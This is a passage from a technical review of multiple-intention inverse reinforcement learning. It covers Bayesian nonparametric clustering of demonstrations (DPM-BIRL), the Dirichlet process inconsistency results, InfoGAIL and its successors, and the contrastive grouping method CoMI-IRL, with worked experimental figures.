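where f is the likelihood of the cluster's demonstrations multiplied by the prior, τ sets the step size and ε is random noise. The gradient term pushes the weights towards a better fit, as in MLIRL, and the noise keeps the sampler exploring. Because the gradient makes uphill proposals more common than the moves that would reverse them, the acceptance probability includes a correction:

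min{1, f(θ*)g(θ*, θ) / [f(θ)g(θ, θ*)]}

Here g(θ, θ*) is the probability density of proposing θ* from θ.

This design avoids two problems with the 2011 method. EM solves a complete IRL problem for every cluster in every round, while DPM-BIRL takes one step, and Choi and Kim found that it converged in much less computing time. DPM-BIRL's planning step also uses the maximum over actions, so planning always converges.

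The method's weak point is how it opens new clusters. The sampler draws each new reward at random, without using the data, and such a reward seldom explains a long drive well. If the new reward makes each of 40 choices 10% less probable than the current one does, the sampler accepts it only 1.5% of the time, even though a few gradient steps might have made it the better explanation.

### Three drivers on a highway

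Choi and Kim first tested DPM-BIRL on an 8 × 8 grid with three randomly generated rewards. They compared it with EM using MLIRL (K = 3, 6 and 9) and with a baseline that ran Bayesian IRL on each demonstration separately. With few demonstrations per reward, neither clustering method grouped the demonstrations well, and both had losses similar to the baseline's. With more demonstrations, both beat the baseline, and DPM-BIRL beat EM at every K.

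Choi and Kim then used the simulated highway, with three artificial drivers. Two prefer speed 3 and avoid collisions, but one prefers the left lane and the other the right. The third prefers speed 2 and collides with other cars. Each driver supplied three drives of 40 steps, and the experiment was repeated with ten sets of drives. The table gives averages and standard errors. The last column gives scores for the rewards inferred for new drives by one of the three drivers.

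| Method | Expected value difference | NMI | Clusters found | Expected value difference, new drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – | – | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| EM, K = 3 | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 2.20 ± 0.20 | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
| EM, K = 6 | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 3.10 ± 0.18 | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 3.30 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
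| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 3.10 ± 0.10 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

EM did worst when K was set to 3, the true number of clusters. The results of individual runs can be worked out from the averages and standard errors, assuming that each run gave a whole number of clusters. At K = 3, the figures fit only if EM found three clusters in three runs, two in six and one in the last. If each two-cluster run simply merged two of the drivers, the average NMI would be 0.74, which is the published value. At K = 6, EM found too few clusters in only one run. DPM-BIRL never found too few, but it found a fourth cluster in three of the ten runs with the uniform prior and in one with the normal prior.

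Merging drivers greatly increased the loss. If the three successful runs at K = 3 had a loss of about 0.35, like DPM-BIRL, the other seven must have averaged more than 6. A merged cluster might contain three drives by someone who avoids other cars and three by someone who aims at them. One reward has to explain both, so its policy will suit at most one of the drivers, and extra drives from the other only make the estimate worse. Fitting each drive separately leaves just 40 choices for estimating six weights, but all 40 come from the right driver, so bad clustering did worse than no clustering. Splitting one driver's drives over two clusters wastes some data, but the loss should be no greater than with separate fits.

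This also explains why EM did better with more clusters than it needed. If each cluster started out attached to one of the three drivers at random, three clusters would cover all three drivers 22% of the time, and six would do so 74% of the time. EM is less random than this, but it can still miss a driver when it has only three clusters.

DPM-BIRL's advantage over EM at K = 6 is less clear than it looks from the averages. Nine runs with a loss of 0.32 and one with a loss of about 6 would give EM's mean loss of 0.89 and standard error of 0.57, so EM probably matched DPM-BIRL except in the run where it merged two drivers. Besides treating K differently, DPM-BIRL has a prior on the rewards and uses a different search procedure. The experiment therefore supports DPM-BIRL as a whole over EM from random starts, but it does not show how much the Dirichlet process contributed.

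### Four ways to play Mario

The next test used an open-source simulator of the game *Mario Bros*. Choi and Kim collected three demonstrations from each of four players. The expert player was good at collecting coins and killing enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and a player nicknamed Speedy Gonzales avoided both. All four tried to reach the end of the level. Because the state space was huge and they had only a simulator, Choi and Kim replaced Bayesian IRL with relative entropy IRL, which does not need the transition function T.

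| Player | DPM-BIRL | EM, K = 4 | EM, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Coin collector | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Enemy killer | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Speedy Gonzales | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

Each number gives the cluster assigned to one demonstration. Choi and Kim count one mistake by DPM-BIRL, which put one of the coin collector's demonstrations in the expert's cluster. But DPM-BIRL also split the enemy killer's demonstrations between two clusters, which is a mistake if the aim is to recover the number of players. NMI calculated from these assignments, with the average of the entropies as the divisor, is 0.83 for DPM-BIRL and about 0.6 for both versions of EM, even after 100 restarts of EM.

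The inferred rewards mostly fit the descriptions of the players. Cluster 2, for example, has a weight of 1.00 on coins and −0.81 on killing enemies. The enemy killer's two clusters both have a weight of 1.00 on killing, but their weights on coins are −1.00 and −0.42. Policies built from the first cluster's reward killed an average of 2.80 enemies and collected 7.55 coins, while those built from the second's killed 1.90 and collected 7.85. Someone without the players' names could not tell whether the single demonstration in cluster 4 came from a milder kind of player or from the same player having a worse game. The description of the expert raises a similar doubt, because being good at two things depends on skill as well as intention.

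### What the inferred number depends on

DPM-BIRL does not require the analyst to set the number of clusters, K, but other settings affect how many it finds. The posterior probability of assigning a demonstration to an existing cluster is proportional to n_k, the number of other demonstrations in that cluster, times the demonstration's likelihood under the cluster's reward. The probability of starting a new cluster is proportional to α times the likelihood averaged over the prior on rewards. A larger α therefore produces more clusters. A wider prior usually produces fewer, because it includes more rewards that explain the demonstration badly. If only a small region of rewards fits a drive, doubling the prior's width for all six highway weights can cut the average likelihood by a factor of up to 64, which has the same effect as dividing α by 64. On the highway task, changing the prior altered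 how often DPM-BIRL found a fourth cluster. Choi and Kim do not report the value of α they used.

Later experiments differ on how much α matters. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied α in a grid world with three true intentions. The number of inferred intentions rose with α, and the expected value difference was lowest for α between 0.5 and 1. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, got similar results for all values from 3 to 10. With their 50 simulated drives, the seating rule alone would produce about 9 clusters on average at α = 3 and 18 at α = 10, but on a simple road their method found the correct number, two.

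The length of the demonstrations may explain part of the difference. Bighashdel and colleagues used demonstrations only eight steps long, which provide little evidence to outweigh the prior. Rajasekaran and colleagues also added a resampling step that removes improbable clusters, so the stability they observed may not carry over to DPM-BIRL.

In a simple case, this approach can find both the right number of reward functions and the right groups. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) tested a similar sampler on a 10 × 10 grid. They scored the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. With two reward types, the sampler found two clusters and scored 1, while maximum-entropy IRL with a single reward scored 0.

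### Why more demonstrations do not settle the number

The posterior may not settle on the true number of groups, K*, however much data there is. Miller and Harrison (2013) prove this in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, using data drawn from a single normal distribution and a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with the correct width. As the data accumulate, the posterior probability that there is only one cluster falls to 0.

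This results from the seating rule. With α = 1, the prior probability that all N demonstrations share a cluster is 1/N. The probability that one particular demonstration is alone and the rest share a cluster is 1/[N(N − 1)]. Since any of the N demonstrations could be the one alone, the total probability of such groupings is 1/(N − 1), slightly more than for a single cluster. Isolating a demonstration that fits well with the others does make the data less probable, but this penalty need not grow with N, while the number of demonstrations that could be isolated does.

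*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the argument to a wide class of models. When α is fixed, the posterior probability of the true number of components does not converge to 1. The result covers data that can take only finitely many values, each with a positive probability. Demonstrations of a fixed length in a finite Markov decision process meet this condition if choices are noisy, so the result applies to DPM-BIRL.

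The theorem allows the error to be small. Let c be the largest possible ratio of a demonstration's likelihood under a single reward to its average likelihood under the prior. With one true group and α = 1, the counting argument above shows that the posterior probability of one cluster is at most about c/(1 + c) in large samples. This bound is 0.67 for c = 2 and 0.999 for c = 1,000. Since c can be huge for a 40-step drive, the posterior probability of the right number of clusters can still be close to 1. The theorem is a greater concern for short demonstrations.

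In practice, the overcount usually consists of a few tiny extra clusters. Miller and Harrison note that researchers often ignore these when counting, and they leave open whether this gives a consistent estimate. Ignoring small clusters is risky when clusters represent people's aims, because a real minority in a small sample looks the same as a spurious cluster. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* recommends setting K high and merging rewards that produce similar behaviour. The analyst then has to choose a similarity threshold, which determines the number of clusters.

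Two remedies are more principled. The first is to put a prior on α instead of fixing it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) show in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that this can restore convergence to the true number of groups, but their general theorem requires that no observation could come from more than one group. Under the noisy-choice model, every reward function gives every action some probability, so the same demonstration could come from any intention and the theorem does not apply.

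The other remedy is an ordinary finite mixture with a prior on the number of groups. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) cites a 1994 proof by Nobile that such a model finds the true number for continuous data, provided that no mixture with fewer groups could produce the same data. Miller and Harrison found that a sampler for this model can be almost identical to one for the Dirichlet process, so switching would take little extra work.

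These guarantees all assume that the model of each group is correct, and Miller and Harrison expect estimates of the number of groups to be much less accurate when it is not. In IRL, a wrong choice sharpness or a missing feature makes the model incorrect. With enough data, the method may then use several clusters to approximate one group whose behaviour no single reward can reproduce. Rajasekaran and colleagues are more hopeful about this, suggesting that separate clusters may be a sign that the model is missing a feature.

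### Later versions and continuous control

Rajasekaran and colleagues combined the seating rule with EM. In each round, their method computes responsibilities for the existing clusters and one new cluster, then takes a single gradient step on each reward. On the 8 × 8 grid, it found the correct number of clusters in seven rounds on average, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's method. In the simple road test, ordinary EM often put all the drives into one cluster even when K was set to the correct value of 2. The seating rule avoided this by opening many clusters early, most of which later emptied.

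Their harder test used 50 drives from a robotics simulator, 25 aggressive and 25 evasive. The method found five clusters, containing 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. The two largest matched the two styles, but the other three, which held a fifth of the drives, matched neither. Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute these small clusters to the program that steered the cars, which followed simulated forces of attraction and repulsion and sometimes drove inconsistently. They regard setting such drives aside as an advantage, but with human drivers nobody would know whether the small clusters were noise or unusual aims.

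Choi and Kim's noisy-choice model assigns probabilities one action at a time, so the probability of a whole path depends partly on how many alternatives the demonstrator had along the way. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) avoided this in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* by using maximum-entropy IRL, which assigns probabilities to whole paths. They also changed the treatment of K by adding a term that favours a small number of clusters.

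They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that sorted onions in two ways. It could pick up and inspect each onion, or roll several at once and remove those that looked blemished. The method found two clusters in most runs and one in a few, so its preference for few clusters sometimes merged the techniques. A robot using the learned rewards came closer to the original sorting performance than robots using rewards from DPM-BIRL or EM. The original rolling technique put 8 of 12 blemished onions in the bin, and the three learned versions put in 6, 5 and 5. Both techniques are ways to remove blemished onions, so these two "intentions" are differences of style.

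Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. All the intentions share the main part of the network, and each new cluster adds a small part. They tested it on grids with between one and six true rewards and compared it with versions fixed at K = 2 and K = 5. Setting K too low or too high increased the loss, so extra clusters are not always as harmless as they were on the two highways.

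Choi and Kim's sampler would work poorly with such a network. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that methods like it converge slowly with many parameters. A network with random weights is also unlikely to fit any demonstration, so the sampler would rarely accept a new cluster. They therefore used variants of EM that choose each demonstration's cluster by a random draw and then improve the network by gradient steps.

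Continuous control remained difficult because assigning a demonstration to a cluster requires its likelihood under every cluster's reward, including that of a possible new cluster. Computing each likelihood requires planning with that reward. When the states can't be listed and planned over one by one, each candidate reward could need its own run of reinforcement learning. Choi and Kim's Mario test shows that a simulator can sometimes replace the transition function, but Bighashdel and colleagues still needed the function itself. As late as 2026, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* described most multiple-intention methods as limited to discrete states, citing a study of students that used 17 discrete features.

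Dividing a continuous space into cells is only a partial solution. Rajasekaran and colleagues divided their simulated road into cells one car long and one lane wide, and concluded that this was enough to distinguish driving styles but did not recover the rewards of the underlying continuous problem.

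## InfoGAIL and imitation with a latent code

Planning with every candidate reward takes too much computation when the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles. One alternative is to learn the behaviour directly, without inferring rewards. Li, Song and Ermon (2017) did this for mixed demonstrations in *InfoGAIL*. They trained a single policy with an extra input, the latent code, whose value selects a kind of behaviour.

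### Imitation without a reward

InfoGAIL builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method for copying one expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train two neural networks together. One is the policy π, which acts in a simulator. The other is a classifier D, called the discriminator, which takes a single state–action pair and estimates the probability that it came from the policy and not from the expert. The objective is

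min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

E_π and E_E are averages over the policy's and the expert's state-action pairs, respectively. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets the weight of this term. Training the discriminator raises the expression, and training the policy lowers it.

The best possible discriminator gives each pair the value D = f_π/(f_π + f_E), where f_π and f_E are the frequencies with which the policy and the expert produce it. D is 2/3 if the policy produces a pair twice as often as the expert, and 1/3 if it produces the pair half as often. The policy's cost is log D, which is −0.41 in the first case and −1.10 in the second, so ordinary reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the pair it produces too rarely. When the frequencies match everywhere, D is 1/2 for every pair and the policy needs no further correction.

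Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from IRL. They proved that the best policy for a reward inferred by maximum causal entropy IRL, with no restriction on the reward's form, reproduces the expert's frequencies exactly. Someone who only wants the policy can therefore skip the reward. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert's performance with every amount of data they tried, while simple supervised copying never exceeded 60% of it. GAIL does not need the transition function T, but it needs a simulator and a lot of practice in it, about as much as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

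GAIL cannot represent a mixed group of demonstrators. Each set of state–action frequencies corresponds to exactly one policy that depends only on the current state. For the hurried and careful drivers, that policy takes each gap fast with probability 0.57, independently of its other choices. It matches the overall frequency of fast choices exactly, but it produces an all-fast drive with probability 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the real drivers. The discriminator can't detect this difference because it scores each choice separately from the others in the same drive.

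### Why a policy may ignore its code

A code held fixed for a whole drive could restore the consistency. Before each drive, the program draws a code c from a distribution p(c), for example 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy becomes π(a|s, c). Ideally, the policy would then drive hurriedly under code 1 and carefully under code 2.

Nothing in the GAIL objective encourages this. The discriminator does not receive the code, so a policy that behaves identically under both codes can score as well as one that uses them. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) addressed the same problem in image generation, using a generator trained on handwritten digits and given a code with ten possible values. Without further encouragement, the images contained almost no information about the code. Adding a term that rewarded such information quickly raised it to 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten,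 which is the maximum for a code with ten equally likely values. The values then largely corresponded to the ten digits, although training used no labels. Matching each value to a digit classified the images with an error rate of 5%.

### A lower bound on the information in the code

Li and colleagues used the same remedy for behaviour. Let τ be a trajectory that the policy generates. The mutual information between code and trajectory is the amount by which seeing the trajectory reduces uncertainty about the code:

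I(c; τ) = H(c) − H(c|τ)

H(c) is fixed because the analyst chooses p(c). The other term is H(c|τ) = −E[log P(c|τ)], where P(c|τ) is the probability that trajectory τ came from code c. This probability is the same kind of quantity as a responsibility in EM, but for a policy instead of a reward.

Instead of working out P(c|τ), Li and colleagues train a network Q to approximate it. For any Q,

E[log P(c|τ)] = E[log Q(c|τ)] + E[KL(P(·|τ) ‖ Q(·|τ))]

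KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. It is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right side smaller. Substituting into the definition gives

I(c; τ) ≥ E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c) = L_I(π, Q)

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between P and Q, so the bound is exact when Q equals P. Training Q raises the bound towards the true mutual information, and training the policy to make its codes easier to recognise raises the bound further.

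With two equally likely codes, H(c) is log 2, or 0.693. If Q gives the correct code a probability of 0.9 on every drive, the bound is 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588. If the policy ignores the code, Q can do no better than to give each code a probability of 0.5, which makes the bound 0.

The bound is easy to estimate because the program sets the code for every drive it generates. Q learns to predict the code from these drives, so it needs no labels for the human demonstrations. Once trained, Q can be applied to those demonstrations, and its output serves as the cluster assignment.

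### The objective and the training loop

InfoGAIL adds the bound to the GAIL objective:

min_(π,Q) max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁L_I(π, Q) − λ₂H(π)

The two main terms do different jobs. The discriminator keeps the policy's behaviour close to the demonstrations, while the information term forces the codes to differ from one another. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes from p(c).
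2. Let the policy generate one trajectory for each code, keeping the code fixed throughout.
3. Update D to separate the policy's state–action pairs from the demonstrators'.
4. Update Q to recover the code from the policy's pairs.
5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, so that D is more often wrong and Q more often right.

Processing whole trajectories of camera images took too much computation, so Li and colleagues simplified Q(c|τ) to Q(c|s, a), which predicts the code from a single state–action pair.

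This limits what Q can detect. Suppose code 1 reproduces the hurried driver and code 2 the careful one. Under the choice probabilities used earlier, one choice at a gap provides about 0.21 of the 0.69 needed to identify the code, and a drive with three gaps provides about 0.43. The simplified bound is still valid, because a pair can't contain more information about the code than the trajectory it came from. But it doesn't reward the policy for differences that show only over a sequence, such as whether a driver changes lane repeatedly or once.

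### Circles, turns and overtaking

Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL on a point moving at constant speed on a plane. Three artificial experts each steered it along a different circular path. The researchers compared InfoGAIL with GAIL and with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action. All three methods received a code with three equally likely values, but only InfoGAIL had the information term. Behavioural cloning drifted away from the paths as its errors built up. GAIL drew circles, but the code did not determine which one. InfoGAIL assigned one value of the code to each path.

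The other experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. A person drove the car to provide demonstrations, and the policy had to steer, accelerate and brake using camera images and a few readings such as speed and damage. In the turning task, the driver took a bend on either the inner or the outer lane. In the passing task, the driver overtook another car on the left or the right. There were 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each, and the code had two equally likely values. Li and colleagues initialised the policy by behavioural cloning and added a constant reward for every step without a crash. At first the policy often crashed and did not distinguish the two manoeuvres. By the end of training, the two values of the code produced clearly different paths, with a few exceptions.

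To measure the grouping, Li and colleagues applied Q to state–action pairs from the human demonstrations. In the turning task it classified almost all of them correctly. For passing, the accuracies were:

| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 50% |
| K-means | No | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | No | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | No | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine | Yes | 85.8% |
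| Convolutional network | Yes | 90.8% |

InfoGAIL scored much closer to the methods that learned from labels than to the other unlabelled ones. K-means had a difficult task, however, because a single camera frame contains little information about a manoeuvre. It might have done better on summaries of whole drives, as used in LiMIIRL. The figures also don't measure how many complete demonstrations InfoGAIL would group correctly. A majority vote over 100 frames would correct nearly all the errors if they are scattered, but any drives in which they are concentrated would stay in the wrong group.

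In the passing task, ordinary GAIL overtook the other car on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which checks state-action pairs individually. The demonstrators were sometimes on the right beside the other car and sometimes on the left ahead of it, but never both in one drive. The discriminator cannot detect this from single pairs. A fixed code helps because Q has to infer the same code at every step, which is harder when a drive starts on one side and ends on the other.

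In the turning task, the researchers also ran the trained policy with the code [0.5, 0.5], an equal blend of the inner-lane and outer-lane codes that never occurred in training. They took the resulting turns as a sign that the policy can generalise somewhat to cases missing from the demonstrations. Blending is relatively safe on a bend because the space between the two lanes is still road, but blending a pass on the left with a pass on the right might steer into the car ahead. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) that the average of several valid actions can be an action no expert would take, a different danger from those of averaging rewards.

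In the 2017 paper, Li and colleagues also compare the average distance that different versions of the program drove, but they used no latent code in these runs, so the results are not evidence for clustering. The version called InfoGAIL averaged 1,227, compared with 914 for GAIL and 1,204 for the human driver. The improvement came from a different training objective for the discriminator, a memory of earlier drives and an added reward for speed. Without the speed reward, the program averaged 1,124, less than the human.

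The experiments show that a code can separate two or three distinct manoeuvres when the analyst supplies the right number, but not that it can separate aims. Someone who overtakes on the left wants the same thing as someone who overtakes on the right, so by the earlier distinctions they differ in style. Li and colleagues do not claim that the code separates aims. They describe it as capturing whatever varies between demonstrations, and their examples include levels of expertise and preferences for different strategies.

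### Two routes to one target

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) developed almost the same method at the same time in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, but started from IRL with several reward functions. They called the latent code an intention and made the reward depend on it. They wanted a policy whose actions vary overall but are predictable once the intention is known, so they sought a large H(π(a|s)) and a small H(π(a|s, i)). Rewriting the second entropy with Bayes' rule produces the term E[log p(i|s, a)], which rewards the policy for state-action pairs that reveal the intention. This term is the part of InfoGAIL's bound that training can change.

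Their tests used simulated robots, and they shuffled the demonstrated state–action pairs to remove all information about order. A two-jointed arm had to reach targets that differed between demonstrations. With as many codes as targets, it learned to reach all of them, whether there were two or four. Without the information term, it reached one of two targets and two of four. A walking robot learned to run forwards, run backwards and jump, each under its own code, but without the term it jumped whatever the code was.

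Hausman and colleagues also tried a continuous code between −1 and 1, which avoids choosing a number of clusters. It separated the targets when there were two, but found only two when there were four. They left discovering the number of tasks automatically to future work.

Hausman and colleagues ran one test with a single target and two codes. The arm reached the target under both codes but took a different route for each, even though all the demonstrations had reached it in one consistent way. They add that the same can happen with several targets if there are more codes than targets.

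In the 2011 puddle experiment, EM's spare clusters were copies that an analyst could recognise and merge. InfoGAIL's information term penalises copies because Q cannot distinguish them. Each spare code must therefore produce different behaviour, so an analyst who sets K too high may see distinct behaviours that correspond to no difference between the demonstrators.

The mutual information term also does not specify which distinction the codes should express. Suppose half of the drivers are hurried and half careful, and half of each group overtake on the left. Two codes could separate the drivers by speed or by overtaking side. If both distinctions are equally easy to recognise, the bound is the same, and chance may decide which grouping the analyst sees.

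### A cluster with a policy but no reward

EM learns a reward function for each cluster, whereas InfoGAIL learns a policy conditioned on a latent code. This difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose a cluster of drivers overtakes on the left, and then roadworks close the left lane. A reward with weights on speed and collisions can be combined with the new transition function to work out what these drivers would do now. The policy records only what they did when the lane was open, so it cannot be used alone to plan for the closure. Planning with an inferred reward in a new setting is still risky, since small errors in the reward can then matter.

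The discriminator D can't serve as a reward function for each cluster. Ho and Ermon describe it as a local cost function that guides the policy during training. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, D is 1/2 everywhere, so it scores every action the same. InfoGAIL also uses a single discriminator for all the codes, so even during training there is no separate score for each cluster.

One advantage of learning policies instead of rewards is that the frequencies of states and actions determine a single policy, whereas many different rewards explain the same behaviour. InfoGAIL also makes no assumption about how reliably people pursue their aims, so it needs no value for the choice sharpness β. Its clusters describe what people did more directly than reward-based clusters do, but they are weaker evidence about what people wanted.

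The analyst must fix the number of codes and their distribution before training. The codes also have no names, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out. Someone has to run the policy under each code, watch what it does and name the code.

A wrong code distribution can distort the groups. Suppose 90 drivers overtake on the left and ten on the right, and the two codes are equally likely. If each code stood for one side, the policy would overtake on the right half the time, and the discriminator would easily detect the excess. To match the data, one code has to cover 50 of the drivers who overtake on the left, and the other has to cover the remaining 40 as well as the ten who overtake on the right.

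### Unequal groups and a few labels

*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with three changes to InfoGAIL. The most important is labelling between 0.5% and 2% of the demonstrations. The method splits the code into a skill, which takes one value per label, and a continuous part that allows variation in style within a skill. A network learns to recognise skills from the labelled demonstrations, and the policy earns a reward when this network recognises the skill specified by its code, so the labels determine which skill each value represents.

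The second change lets the program learn the code distribution. A program can't easily adjust the probabilities p₁ to p_K by gradient steps, because drawing one of K categories is a jump. Fu and colleagues replace the draw with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax:

c_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/t) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/t)

Each g is random noise from a fixed distribution, and t is a temperature. At low temperatures, one of the c_i is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, but c still changes smoothly with p. Since the policy's overall behaviour has to match the demonstrations, training moves the probabilities p towards the true sizes of the groups. These probabilities correspond to the shares ρ in EM.

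Finally, Fu and colleagues use the unlabelled demonstrations to train the recognition network. They train it to make confident predictions for each state–action pair while keeping the overall proportions of those predictions close to the learned code distribution. The second condition prevents the network from putting everything into one group.

They tested the method on moving points and simulated robots with three to six kinds of behaviour, mixed in very unequal amounts. The table gives the NMI between the code and the behaviour that the policy produced under it. This NMI measures how well the codes control the policy, so it isn't comparable with Choi and Kim's, which measures how well the demonstrations were grouped.

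| Method | Share of data labelled | Learns code distribution | Reaching arm, six targets | Humanoid, three gaits | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | None | No | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| InfoGAIL | None | No | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | None | Yes | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ACGAIL | All | No | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, fixed distribution | 0.5–2% | No | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
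| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5–2% | Yes | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels. Elastic-InfoGAIL learns the code distribution without labels, and on average it did no better than InfoGAIL. It also uses an extra training term that suits images better than robot motion, so the missing labels may not fully explain its result. But Ess-InfoGAIL with a fixed code distribution achieved more than four fifths of the full method's gain over InfoGAIL.

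Even with labels for all the data, ACGAIL did worse than Ess-InfoGAIL did with a few. Fu and colleagues suggest that the unequal groups hampered ACGAIL's classifier, whereas their own small labelled set had equal amounts of each behaviour. This balance helped the method handle rare behaviours. In the arm task, the NMI fell only from 0.70 to 0.63 as the largest group grew from 20 to 200 times the size of the smallest. At 200 times, each rare behaviour had only about two unlabelled demonstrations.

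Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a preset number of behaviours, K, and some labels for each. This is reasonable when training a robot to walk and jump, but it seriously restricts anyone studying people, because an analyst who can label examples from every group already knows what the groups are. A minority that nobody has thought of gets no label and no code. Mone and Oliehoek have since tested the method with the wrong K, as part of their case for grouping behaviour first.

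### Codes and lost behaviours since 2025

Researchers still use latent codes, mostly to give machines a range of skills. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) describes controllers for legged robots that use a discrete code to select a gait or a continuous one to move smoothly between skills. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the mutual-information idea to language models to make their answers to the same question more varied. Other researchers choose labels in advance. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) trains policies to follow labelled styles.

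Many robotics researchers have moved from adversarial training to diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of actions in several steps. Different noise can lead to different actions, so researchers expected these policies to preserve varied behaviour without a latent code. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that they often do not. In their test, a robot could turn a T-shaped block clockwise or anticlockwise, and every batch of training data contained both directions equally. Yet each of ten trained policies settled on one direction, choosing it in 97.6% of runs on average. That direction varied from policy to policy, so the task itself did not favour either.

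Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to randomly pairing actions with noise during training, which tends to make the network average the two directions. Pairing each action with similar noise raised the share of the neglected behaviour by a factor of 6 to 14.6 in three simulated tasks, without labels or a preset number of groups. The method preserves variety, but the resulting policy has no latent code that assigns a demonstration to a group.

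*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces the latent code by adding a small network to a trained diffusion policy. The network chooses the policy's noise according to the code. A classifier predicts the code from the states the robot visits, and the same lower bound as in InfoGAIL rewards recognisable codes. The classifier uses states rather than actions because different joint movements can move a robot's hand in the same way. Keeping the bound as a reward during later reinforcement learning stops the policy from keeping only the most successful behaviour.

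Datres and colleagues explain that if a situation allows K equally common kinds of action, a code must carry at least log K of information about the action to reproduce each demonstrated kind without error. They prove that policies that infer the code from the demonstrated action, and are penalized for doing so, cannot reach this amount if the penalty is heavy enough. They also found that several standard robot benchmarks contain little variety in kinds of action, and that a network predicting a single action does about as well on them. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a method can separate groups.

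Mone and Oliehoek raise the more basic objection that the grouping in InfoGAIL and its successors depends on the success of the imitation. Q is trained only on the policy's behaviour. If the policy never manages to overtake on the left, Q has no examples of it, and its assignments for the demonstrators who did so are guesses. When the groups look wrong, it is hard to tell whether the clustering failed or the policy could not perform one of the behaviours.

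## Grouping behaviour before inferring rewards

Mone and Oliehoek trace this difficulty to an assumption shared by EM, the Bayesian methods and latent codes that two demonstrations are similar if the same reward or policy explains both. Under this assumption, errors in the rewards or policies can cause errors in the grouping, and vice versa. Their own method, Contrastive Multi-Intention IRL (CoMI-IRL), instead groups demonstrations that look alike and then infers a reward for each group, so an analyst can inspect the groups before reward learning begins.

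If a group mixes two behaviours, the reward inferred from it will be less accurate, and no later step corrects the grouping. EM, by contrast, can revise a bad grouping as its reward estimates improve.

### From demonstrations to clusters

CoMI-IRL first turns each demonstration into a vector of 32 numbers, called an embedding. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, computes the embedding from the whole sequence of states and actions, and CoMI-IRL then scales it to length 1.

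Nobody tells the network which demonstrations are similar. Instead, the program passes each one through the network twice, switching off a random tenth of the network's units each time. It then trains the network to match the two resulting embeddings, z and z′. The loss for one pair is

ℓ(z, z′) = −log[exp(z·z′/t) / Σ_u exp(z·u/t)]

where u runs over all the other embeddings in the batch, including z′, and t is a temperature. The product z·u is 1 for identical embeddings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose t = 0.5 and the product is 0.9 for z′, but 0.5 and 0.1 for the embeddings of two other demonstrations. The fraction is then 0.61 and the loss 0.50. Training lowers the loss by pulling z and z′ together and pushing the others away.

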